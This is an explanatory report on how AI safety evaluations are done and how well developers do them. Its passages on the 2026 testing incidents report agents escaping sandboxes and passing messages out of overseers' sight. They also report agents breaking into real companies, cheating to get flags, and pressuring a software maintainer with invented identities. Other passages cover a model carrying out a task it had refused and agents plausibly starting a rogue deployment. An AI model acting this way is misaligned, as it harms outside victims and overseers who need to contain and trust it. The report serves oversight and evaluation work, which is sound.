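# Safety-evaluation skill across AI developers: how it is distributed, measured and certified

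## What safety evaluators do and what skill it takes

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm. Evaluators may test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it lies and cheats when it appears to be unobserved. Developers, the companies that train AI models, use the results to decide when to release a model and what safeguards to put on it. Outsiders learn the results mostly from the system card, which the developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model and what it found.

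An evaluator is a person or organisation that designs, runs or interprets such tests. Evaluation skill, or competence, is the ability to produce safety evaluations whose conclusions are correct and properly qualified. For example, a team that tests a model for one afternoon, sees nothing alarming and declares it safe has evaluated it badly even if the model turns out to be harmless, because so little testing cannot support that conclusion.

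### Who tests models

A model's first testers are the developer's own staff. Anthropic began testing its Claude models for hacking ability in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises and has since added harder sets, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company also hires external evaluators, meaning evaluators from outside the developer. It says it does this because they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone and give an independent assessment.

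Some external evaluators are private firms, such as Irregular, which builds and runs cybersecurity tests for several large developers. Others are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies how capable and well-behaved AI systems are when they work on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

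Governments have their own testers too. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the standards agency NIST. Such bodies from nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network issued *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators.

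Lawmakers took a much closer interest in all these organisations in 2026, largely because of a run of accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using software tools) had left a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers then made similar disclosures. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, wrote that policymakers no longer wanted companies to assess themselves. California passed two laws in September, one on bodies that assess AI systems and one on AI auditors. An audit checks a developer's claims, processes or compliance against a stated standard, and an auditor may never interact with the model. Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the new system and to consider placing auditors inside the companies, Asianet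 Newsable reported.

The accidents only partly explain the move toward outside scrutiny. It was already under way in July, when Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring outside audits of large developers, because the Hugging Face break-in became public only that month. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois and California laws. In September, executives of six companies also signed a pledge, unveiled by President Trump, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

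### One evaluation, step by step

To test before release whether a new model could help people carry out cyberattacks, a developer starts by describing the threat. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* lists three steps that come before test design: define how the result will feed into a decision, identify the critical capabilities, and set a threshold for each. The threat has to be specific, because testing whether a model can coach an untrained criminal through hacking a dentist's office gives little information about whether it can help a government's hackers find unknown flaws in widely used software. Describing the threat takes someone who knows how real attacks proceed and where attackers get stuck. Unskilled teams tend to skip this step, run a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and decide afterwards what danger the score represents.

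The most common kind of task in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the evaluator hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in the network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. These challenges are easy to score, but AISI found limits in them and began to build cyber ranges, as staff explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A cyber range is a controlled, simulated network in which the agent has to carry out a long chain of steps.

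The question at this stage is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read the test items where they can, check that the difficulty suits the models, and consider contamination, the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. A test set no longer separates strong models once they all score nearly perfectly on it. A careless team picks tasks because they are popular or already installed in its software, then reports "hacking ability" when it has measured something closer to recall of published puzzles.

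The evaluator then has to draw out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. Models often refuse to attack a system, misread the instructions or give up early, and a determined attacker would work around these problems. AISI, for instance, tests models with the developer's misuse filters switched off. Good elicitation takes engineering ability and long experience with how models fail, since the evaluator must tell whether a model is unable to do a task or just didn't do it this time. The beginner's mistake is to try each task once with a default prompt and record every refusal as an inability.

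If a model succeeds on 15% of independent attempts at a task, a single attempt will probably fail and make the model look weak. But the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one success is about 80%. An attacker who can easily try ten times will therefore usually succeed.

That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, though. Another model might always solve the same 3 of 20 tasks and always fail the other 17. It would also score 15%, and its score would still be 15% after ten tries at each task. An evaluator who reports only the average cannot tell these two models apart. How much repeated tries help an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success and whether nine failures would set off an alarm. The International Network warns that evaluators can also take elicitation too far and overfit,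 tuning the prompts so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects what the model could do elsewhere.

Measuring hacking ability in this way means asking a model to attack something, often without its usual safeguards, so evaluators run agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agent can reach. Containing a model takes ordinary security engineering and the habit of treating the model as a possible intruder. A weak team assumes the sandbox has no route to the internet because the plan shows none, and never tests whether that is true. The International Network's guide covers automatically graded question-and-answer tests and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, including how to configure a sandbox.

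An agent can score well by cheating, even when scoring only involves checking for a flag. The published version of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks behind the Hugging Face incident, requires the agent to produce the right flag and to get it by using the intended weakness. The version that OpenAI ran internally did not check the second condition, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and most of the agents on that incident's message board had obtained the correct flag by cheating. Counting such flags as solutions overstates skill at the task. For answers in prose, evaluators often have another AI model do the grading. The International Network considers comparing these grades with human judgements on a representative sample to be one of the most important safeguards. A good evaluator doesn't accept a grader's score unchecked, and reads transcripts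 of successes as well as failures.

The next step is statistical analysis, and small tests are much less informative than they look. Suppose the model solves 10 tasks out of 20. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is the observed share p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tasks. With p at 0.5 and n at 20, the margin is about 0.22, so the interval runs from roughly 28% to 72%. The result is about as consistent with a model that fails most tasks of this kind as with one that solves most of them. If the developer's next model solves 13 of 20, a similar calculation gives a range for the difference from about 15 points worse to 45 points better. Shrinking the margin on a single score to five points would take about 385 tasks, which is not feasible for elaborate cyber ranges.

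Repeating the same 20 tasks shows more precisely how the model does on those tasks, but not how it would do on others of the same kind. NIST has proposed regression models that separate these two sources of uncertainty and estimate how hard each question is. When its statisticians tried them on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks, the regression models in many cases estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. An unskilled team usually makes the simpler error of reporting "50%" with no interval and ranking models on differences that chance could easily produce.

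Interpreting a score means deciding what it shows about the world. This is the hardest part to teach, and the International Network's guide does not cover it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results carry over to settings outside the test. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The classic mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because the test did not find it. The opposite mistake is to treat every test as worthless because none is conclusive. Despite the difficulty he describes, Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. A skilled interpreter works out which rival explanations the test has ruled out and claims no more than that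 supports.

The last step is to write the report. To judge a result, readers need to know how many attempts and which tools the model had, which safeguards were off, how long the evaluators worked and what they left untested. Poor reports give the headline figure and omit these conditions, and system cards often give little detail on them. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes a list of questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide, NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Good reporting takes clear writing and some willingness to look less impressive.

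Few people have all of these abilities. Someone who knows how criminals enter a network seldom also knows what a regression model is for, and people with either skill may be bad at securing a sandbox. Evaluation skill therefore belongs mostly to teams, and a team that does seven of the steps very well can still ruin the result by doing the eighth badly.

### Skill and its neighbours

Resources, access, independence and willingness all affect safety evaluations, and people often mistake their effects for differences in evaluators' skill. Resources include money, computing power, staff and time. Access depends partly on trust. Developers let AISI switch off misuse filters because they trust it as a testing partner, while an equally skilled team without that permission would partly be measuring the filters. Independence means freedom from financial, commercial or career pressure that could bias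 the findings, and an expert can lack it and still be skilled. Some organisations could also test well but choose not to.

An episode at Anthropic shows that a developer can be willing to investigate its own tests and still do so in a somewhat flawed way. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic voluntarily searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found three incidents. But the search, which relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Correcting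 the first review and publishing the correction are what one would hope for from a competent team.

Expert teams regularly get only a few days to evaluate a model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and SecureBio ended up with four, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. Such shortages come from a lack of resources and bargaining power, and skill can't make up for the missing time, but it does affect how a team responds. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the timetable, whereas an unskilled team would have answered the broad question anyway. A narrow conclusion that the evidence supports is competent work, even if it leaves the developer's most important question unanswered.

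A novice who runs an expert's automated tool poses the reverse difficulty. Free software such as Inspect and Moonshot comes with many benchmarks built in, and the International Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. The novice may well get the right number, in which case the evaluation is sound and the skill behind it belongs to whoever built the tool. But unlike an expert, the novice doesn't notice problems the builder did not foresee, and reports the result anyway. For example, the model might refuse half the questions, the grader might mark a valid answer wrong, or the benchmark might have become too easy.

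Experienced evaluators can also depend on tools. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, and relied heavily on AI to read more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators knew what the AI might have got wrong and told their readers.

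The third case, a capable team that publishes nothing, is harder to judge because outsiders can't distinguish it from a team that does poor work or none. The team has the skill by the definition, since its conclusions can be correct and properly qualified even if only the developer's executives read them. Silence is weak evidence of incompetence, because companies also keep quiet for commercial, legal or security reasons. This makes it harder to rank developers by what they publish, and it is a reason to test evaluators directly on problems whose answers the examiner already knows.

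### The testing incidents of 2026

The incidents that brought evaluators to public notice all happened during safety evaluations, specifically in cybersecurity tests. They fall into three groups with different causes.

The Hugging Face case began in May and June, when OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, and started leaving each other messages on a shared internal system. In July, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, agents stuck on difficult tasks used such channels to cooperate, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that the source was an OpenAI test (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, CNN).

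One warning came in late May, when an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board. Another came on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team rebuilt the shared system after an outage, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

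The second group of incidents traces back largely to one fault at Irregular, a supplier that four developers shared. In the cases Anthropic reported, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the access was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude mistook real companies' systems for part of the exercise and broke into them by basic means. In August Meta reported a similar incident, which Irregular described as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Irregular then acknowledged that the incidents at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, excluding the Hugging Face affair, were all one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven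 weeks apart*).

The third incident happened at AISI, a government institute, where security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge across seven models. In 10 of them, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent had broken out of containment.

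Commentators disagreed over what to blame. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, said OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals", while Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos argued that such tests belong on machines with no internet connection. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle". She said that however well an evaluator hardens the sandbox, the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same.

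The two sides can be tested against each incident by asking whether a competent team, using methods known at the time, would have prevented it. In the Irregular cases, such a team plainly would have. The models got out through an open path, so Cotra's argument about ever more capable agents does not apply. Anthropic classed its incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test) than to a failure of the model's alignment. It said that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading more transcripts would have helped. Checking the routes was by far the most promising of these, because trying the connection before the tests began would have exposed the fault at once. The three incidents in Anthropic's original review involved six runs out of 141,006, so someone who read a thousand transcripts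 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of those runs.

The failure was in a narrow, unglamorous skill, and it happened at the handover between two organisations. It happened even though the specialist firm publishes guidance on evaluation design and the developers are among the most experienced in the world.

AISI's case is more mixed. Some task prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly treated the challenge as unsolvable within its scope. That was an error, but leaving internet access open was a deliberate choice and a common one in the field, because a test without it can understate what a real attacker would achieve. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means to fix the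 problem. The incident suggests that evaluation skill goes out of date, and that a practice suited to the models of 2025 could be a mistake a year later.

OpenAI's case gives Cotra the most support. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and no evaluator can promise that a sandbox has none. The difficulty of the test also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, evaluators need tasks beyond it, and agents that will not give up on such tasks are the most likely to look for solutions outside the sandbox. Better containment does not solve that problem. OpenAI also found that one training run behind the main model had rewarded this sort of probing, a training fault that the people running the test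 could have detected but not repaired.

Even so, the break-in came weeks after the first signs, and more alert staff could have stopped the evaluation in June. Limited methods may explain why the staff did not prevent the agents' first escape, but the staff failed to understand it for more than a month because they lacked skill, or at least organisation. The later investigation had a problem that diligence could not have removed, because one of the AI agents that helped the outside researchers read the records had taken part in the hack. The researchers do not believe that it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

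## How safety testing differs from one developer to another

Even the most experienced developers test their models in quite different ways, and they differ more from the rest of the industry than from each other. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

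### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They used system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute published the averages but kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

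Risk Assessment is the domain closest to evaluation skill. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, human uplift trials (controlled studies of whether a model helps people do harm), independent review of the developer's own evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. The highest grade was C+, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received. Meta got D+ and xAI got D-. Mistral of France and three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, got F. On the panel's scale, a C means partial assessments of uneven quality with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

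These grades are based on what each company discloses about one flagship model. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. The evidence tables it gave the experts are therefore more useful than the grades.

### What the developers report

The tables sort tests into five risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, perhaps secretly), and manipulation of people.

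| Developer and model | Grade | Risk areas with reported tests | Elicitation reported | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | All five | Repeated attempts, tools, refusals removed | UK AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Four (no manipulation) | Repeated attempts, tools, refusals reduced | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, US CAISI, individual experts |
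| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | All five | Longer reasoning, tools, multi-turn prompts | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Four (no manipulation) | Repeated attempts, tools, refusals removed | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Four (no AI research) | Safeguards removed | None named |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | No details | None | None, by its own account |
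| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | None | None | None found |

Readers cannot work out the grades from this table. Two reviewers said OpenAI had the broadest coverage of risks, but their evidence includes no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests in all five areas. The reviewers may have meant the range of tests within each area, which is wide at OpenAI.

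Developers can also test for the same capability in very different ways. To judge whether GPT-5.5 could automate AI research, OpenAI gave it several sets of tasks, one of which included 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public research-engineering benchmark, leaving out two that need internet access. Anthropic ran task-based tests but based its decision instead on whether its models' abilities had begun to grow at twice the earlier pace, and on a senior officer's judgement of whether Opus 4.7 could replace its researchers.

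Developers don't rate risk on a common scale. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" capability, and Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold. Each company wrote its own thresholds, so these results don't show that Gemini was the least dangerous of the three.

Elicitation is easier to compare, at least in cybersecurity. Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts at each challenge in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and allowed up to 100 guesses at the flag. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of its professional-level challenges and reported how often the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. Anthropic made 10 attempts at each Cybench challenge. By this measure, Meta tested at least as hard as the three developers graded above it.

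xAI reported that Grok 4.1 solved 39% of Cybench without saying how many attempts it allowed. Anthropic reported 96% on single attempts for Opus 4.7, on a subset of 35 challenges. Much of that gap is probably real, since Opus 4.7 is a newer model. But no outsider can tell whether more thorough testing would have raised xAI's figure to 42% or to 60%.

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model. This is a serious omission because an uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, which comes much closer to measuring the danger than a test of what the model can answer. Some developers had run such trials before. Anthropic ran two for the earlier Opus 4.6, and in one it asked PhD-level experts to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, giving novices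 either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Index's researchers found no mention of a randomised trial from OpenAI since its GPT-5 system card.

Developers differ in which outside testers they use, how long they give them and what they let them see. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. Three weeks is 15 working days, fewer than the 20 an independent evaluation often needs under the AEF-1 standard. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers model versions without refusal training, and Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only AISI as an outside tester, but let it read the model's full written reasoning.

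The timing of outside tests also matters, because a developer's own staff can start using a model widely before its public release. Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use began, while OpenAI's finished after. Meta also named more outside firms than any other developer, but some of them advised on the design and interpretation of tests, and the number of firms doesn't show how deep the testing was.

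### Biology tests for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1

OpenAI and xAI both tested their models for abilities relevant to biological weapons, so they would look the same on a checklist. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for six biology benchmarks, all public and five multiple-choice. xAI removed the model's safeguards for the tests and compared the scores with human results, mostly from earlier studies.

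Grok 4.1 scored well above the human baseline on general hazardous knowledge (87% to 61%) and on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories (61% to 22%). It roughly matched the human baseline on two tests of finding faults in laboratory protocols, and scored below it on reading scientific figures (34% to 77%) and planning genetic cloning (46% to 60%).

The card doesn't state what score would have signalled danger, and it names no outside tester. xAI responded to the results by adding filters, which missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and 20% of those that used a prompt-injection attack. The card doesn't explain why the score on BioLP-Bench, one of the two protocol tests, fell from 47% for Grok 4 to 37% for Grok 4.1. The cause could be chance, a real loss of ability or a faulty set-up. A careful evaluator would want to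 know which, because a faulty set-up would cast doubt on the other scores.

xAI was candid in places. It warned that the human baselines probably understate what a specialist could do. It also disclosed that earlier cards had reported refusal rates for English prompts only, because of an error in the settings.

One of the seven biology tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 was based on ProtocolQA, a benchmark that xAI also used. OpenAI turned 108 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, which are harder and more realistic, and had 19 PhD scientists take the test. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 54%, whereas Grok 4.1 had matched the human score of 79% on the multiple-choice version. The two models could therefore have quite similar abilities, even though only Grok 4.1 matched the human score on its test.

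For another test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory and wrote three questions about each. The procedures are not available online, so a model cannot have memorised them. On a third test, OpenAI reported a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on how well the model could have scored without refusing. For four of the seven tests, OpenAI also stated a score that would raise concern or call for further investigation.

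This much detail allows outsiders to criticise the tests. In one test, OpenAI showed GPT-5.5 five candidate proteins, exactly one of which bound to the target, without telling the model how many did. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50% correct. GPT-5.5 solved only 0.4% of the problems at least once in four attempts, and OpenAI concluded that it had minimal ability to identify the working protein.

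Someone who knew that there was one right answer would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of guessing it at least once in four tries, which is above the level of concern. A score near zero therefore probably reflects both what the model knew and how it answered, for example by naming several proteins or none. OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, but this test supports it only weakly.

Two outside teams also tested GPT-5.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in security-relevant biological abilities over a version of GPT-5 with refusals removed. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions, with content filters switched off, from April 2 to April 9. It ran automated tests, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours conversing with the models.

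SecureBio noticed that the model sometimes declined a task and then largely completed it. On one protein-design task, the model refused in every run, yet often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. An automatic count of refusals would have missed this. SecureBio reported that it didn't systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and that high refusal rates limited some of its conclusions.

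The headline virology scores for Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of questions. xAI used only the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, and Grok 4.1 scored 61%. SecureBio tested the later GPT-5.5 version on the full set, which includes questions with images, and measured 52%. That was the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the full test.

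The comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI. Grok 4.1 came out five months before SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, and the Index graded it even though a newer card was available. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 7, 2026) assesses the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The later *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on AI research and development, the area that reviewers had called a gaping hole. Another version of that card lists ProtocolQA in the open-ended form that OpenAI uses. xAI's choice of tests has moved toward OpenAI's, but this does not mean that xAI runs or interprets them as well as OpenAI does.

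### Who checks a developer's own evaluations

The Index lists independent review as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. In an independent review, outsiders check a developer's internal evaluations for accuracy, quality and sound interpretation. This differs from external testing. SecureBio ran its own tests on GPT-5.5 but did not check whether OpenAI's seven tests supported OpenAI's conclusions. An independent reviewer might have raised the problem with the protein test before publication.

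The row describes the nine flagship models fairly but makes the industry as a whole look worse than it is. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, with access to unredacted drafts and other non-public evidence (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help. The row omits both reviews, presumably because the Index graded Opus 4.7.

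METR's next review was harsher. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be very low, but judging whether a conclusion follows from the evidence is central to evaluation skill, and expert reviewers found that a developer with the joint-highest grade had fallen short. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the non-public material needed to make that judgement. Few other developers have submitted their reasoning to this kind of review, so the absence of similar criticism is not evidence that they reason better.

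METR has also made its own assessment across several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and editorial independence for this report than in earlier engagements. METR studied their most capable internal models and, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The assessment goes well beyond a few days of pre-release testing, but it gives METR's view of the risk and does not check each company's tests.

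Outside review was not yet routine by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, may request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), issued in July, OpenAI used its own framework to rate three of its new models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

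### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) and combined the weighted scores.

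Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion, and found that a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods. The 54% is more damning because a company could reach it using only practices that AI companies have already put in writing.

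The third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42, scored 24%. SaferAI had helped to write it, which the researchers disclosed. Some weaknesses were almost universal. For instance, no company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified.

A high score shows that a company has made clear promises, not that it tests well. xAI matched Google DeepMind on identifying risks (22%) and matched both Google DeepMind and Anthropic on analysing them (21%), yet its reported tests of Grok 4.1 were far less thorough than theirs. Meta's framework narrowly outscored Google DeepMind's overall, largely because it made more explicit commitments, but the Index, which also looked at tests, put Google DeepMind clearly ahead.

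Stelling and colleagues explain why a company's practice may not match its promises. Under their criteria, a company earns credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. A company can also promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack the expertise. Or it can break its promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The criteria can also underrate a company, since one with excellent evaluators but a vague policy document would score badly.

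### What silence shows

These comparisons are a weak guide to competence. Publishing little doesn't prove that a developer lacks skill, and developers that publish extensively can still make serious mistakes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have the four best grades in Risk Assessment, but they are also the four whose test environments were left open to the internet by a fault at Irregular. They were exposed partly because they hire outside testers at all. A developer that commissions no outside tests cannot have a mix-up with a supplier, and one that never searches its records will find no incidents to disclose.

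When a developer publishes no safety tests, how much that reveals about its skill depends on what skilled developers in the same position normally do. In an invented example where 90% of skilled developers and 30% of unskilled ones publish their tests, an unskilled developer is seven times as likely to publish nothing (70% against 10%), so the absence of published tests is fairly strong evidence of a lack of skill. If only 30% of skilled developers and 10% of unskilled ones publish, an unskilled developer is only about 1.3 times as likely to publish nothing (90% against 70%), which is hardly evidence at all. The absence of published tests can therefore be much stronger evidence against one developer than against another.

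A developer may report no safety tests because it ran none. The clearest case is Z.ai, which told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release. But Z.ai also said that it released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, so it evidently evaluated something, though it gave no details. The other F grades are based on even less information. The institute had no survey answers from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral and found no published tests from them in any of the five risk areas, so their F grades mean that outsiders have no evidence of credible testing.

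Some safety tests become public late or not at all. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosed safety testing. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, describes how the company evaluates the model's behaviour. The card is evidence that xAI does test the model, but because it appeared after the release, it doesn't show that the tests came before it. Outsiders don't see every result even from OpenAI, a relatively open developer, which told the Index's researchers that some evaluators, including government ones, prefer not to make their full findings public.

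The legal setting matters most for the Chinese companies, which answer mainly to regulators, whereas American developers typically make voluntary commitments and publish documents to show that they are keeping them. China's national rules require AI services to file their algorithms, undergo security assessments before deployment, label AI-generated content and keep records of training data. They also regulate what a model must refuse. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the security assessment. It is officially voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge compliance, so companies have little choice but to follow it.

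This explains only some of the silence. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly covers the catastrophic risks in the institute's Risk Assessment domain. A Chinese developer could therefore pass every compulsory assessment without testing whether its model helps someone build a biological weapon.

That may be changing. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities to watch for, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. The draft would also have companies set up an evaluation committee and report their methods, including false positives and false negatives. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national policy document, recommends regular tests for loss of control. Neither document is binding. The institute says it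 is unclear whether companies are more likely to follow drafts like these or the voluntary promises common in the United States.

The grades in this domain also leave out some signs of Chinese safety work. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds weaknesses in real software. Anthropic uses the same test in its cyber risk assessment, but Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability, so the institute did not count it as risk assessment. In a different domain, reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its model's tendencies toward misalignment.

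Chinese institutes also work on AI safety. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The evidence tables concentrate on what each company disclosed about one model, so an institute could evaluate Chinese models extensively without affecting any of the grades.

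## Whether money, staff and training explain the differences

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which share the best grade for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, are also among the richest companies in it. They may have earned that grade because they can afford better evaluations. Whether they did depends on their evaluation capacity, meaning the salaries, computing power, experts in fields such as biology and computer security, test infrastructure and time that go into building skill. Capacity differs from wealth because a rich company can decide to spend very little on testing.

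### Budgets and headcounts

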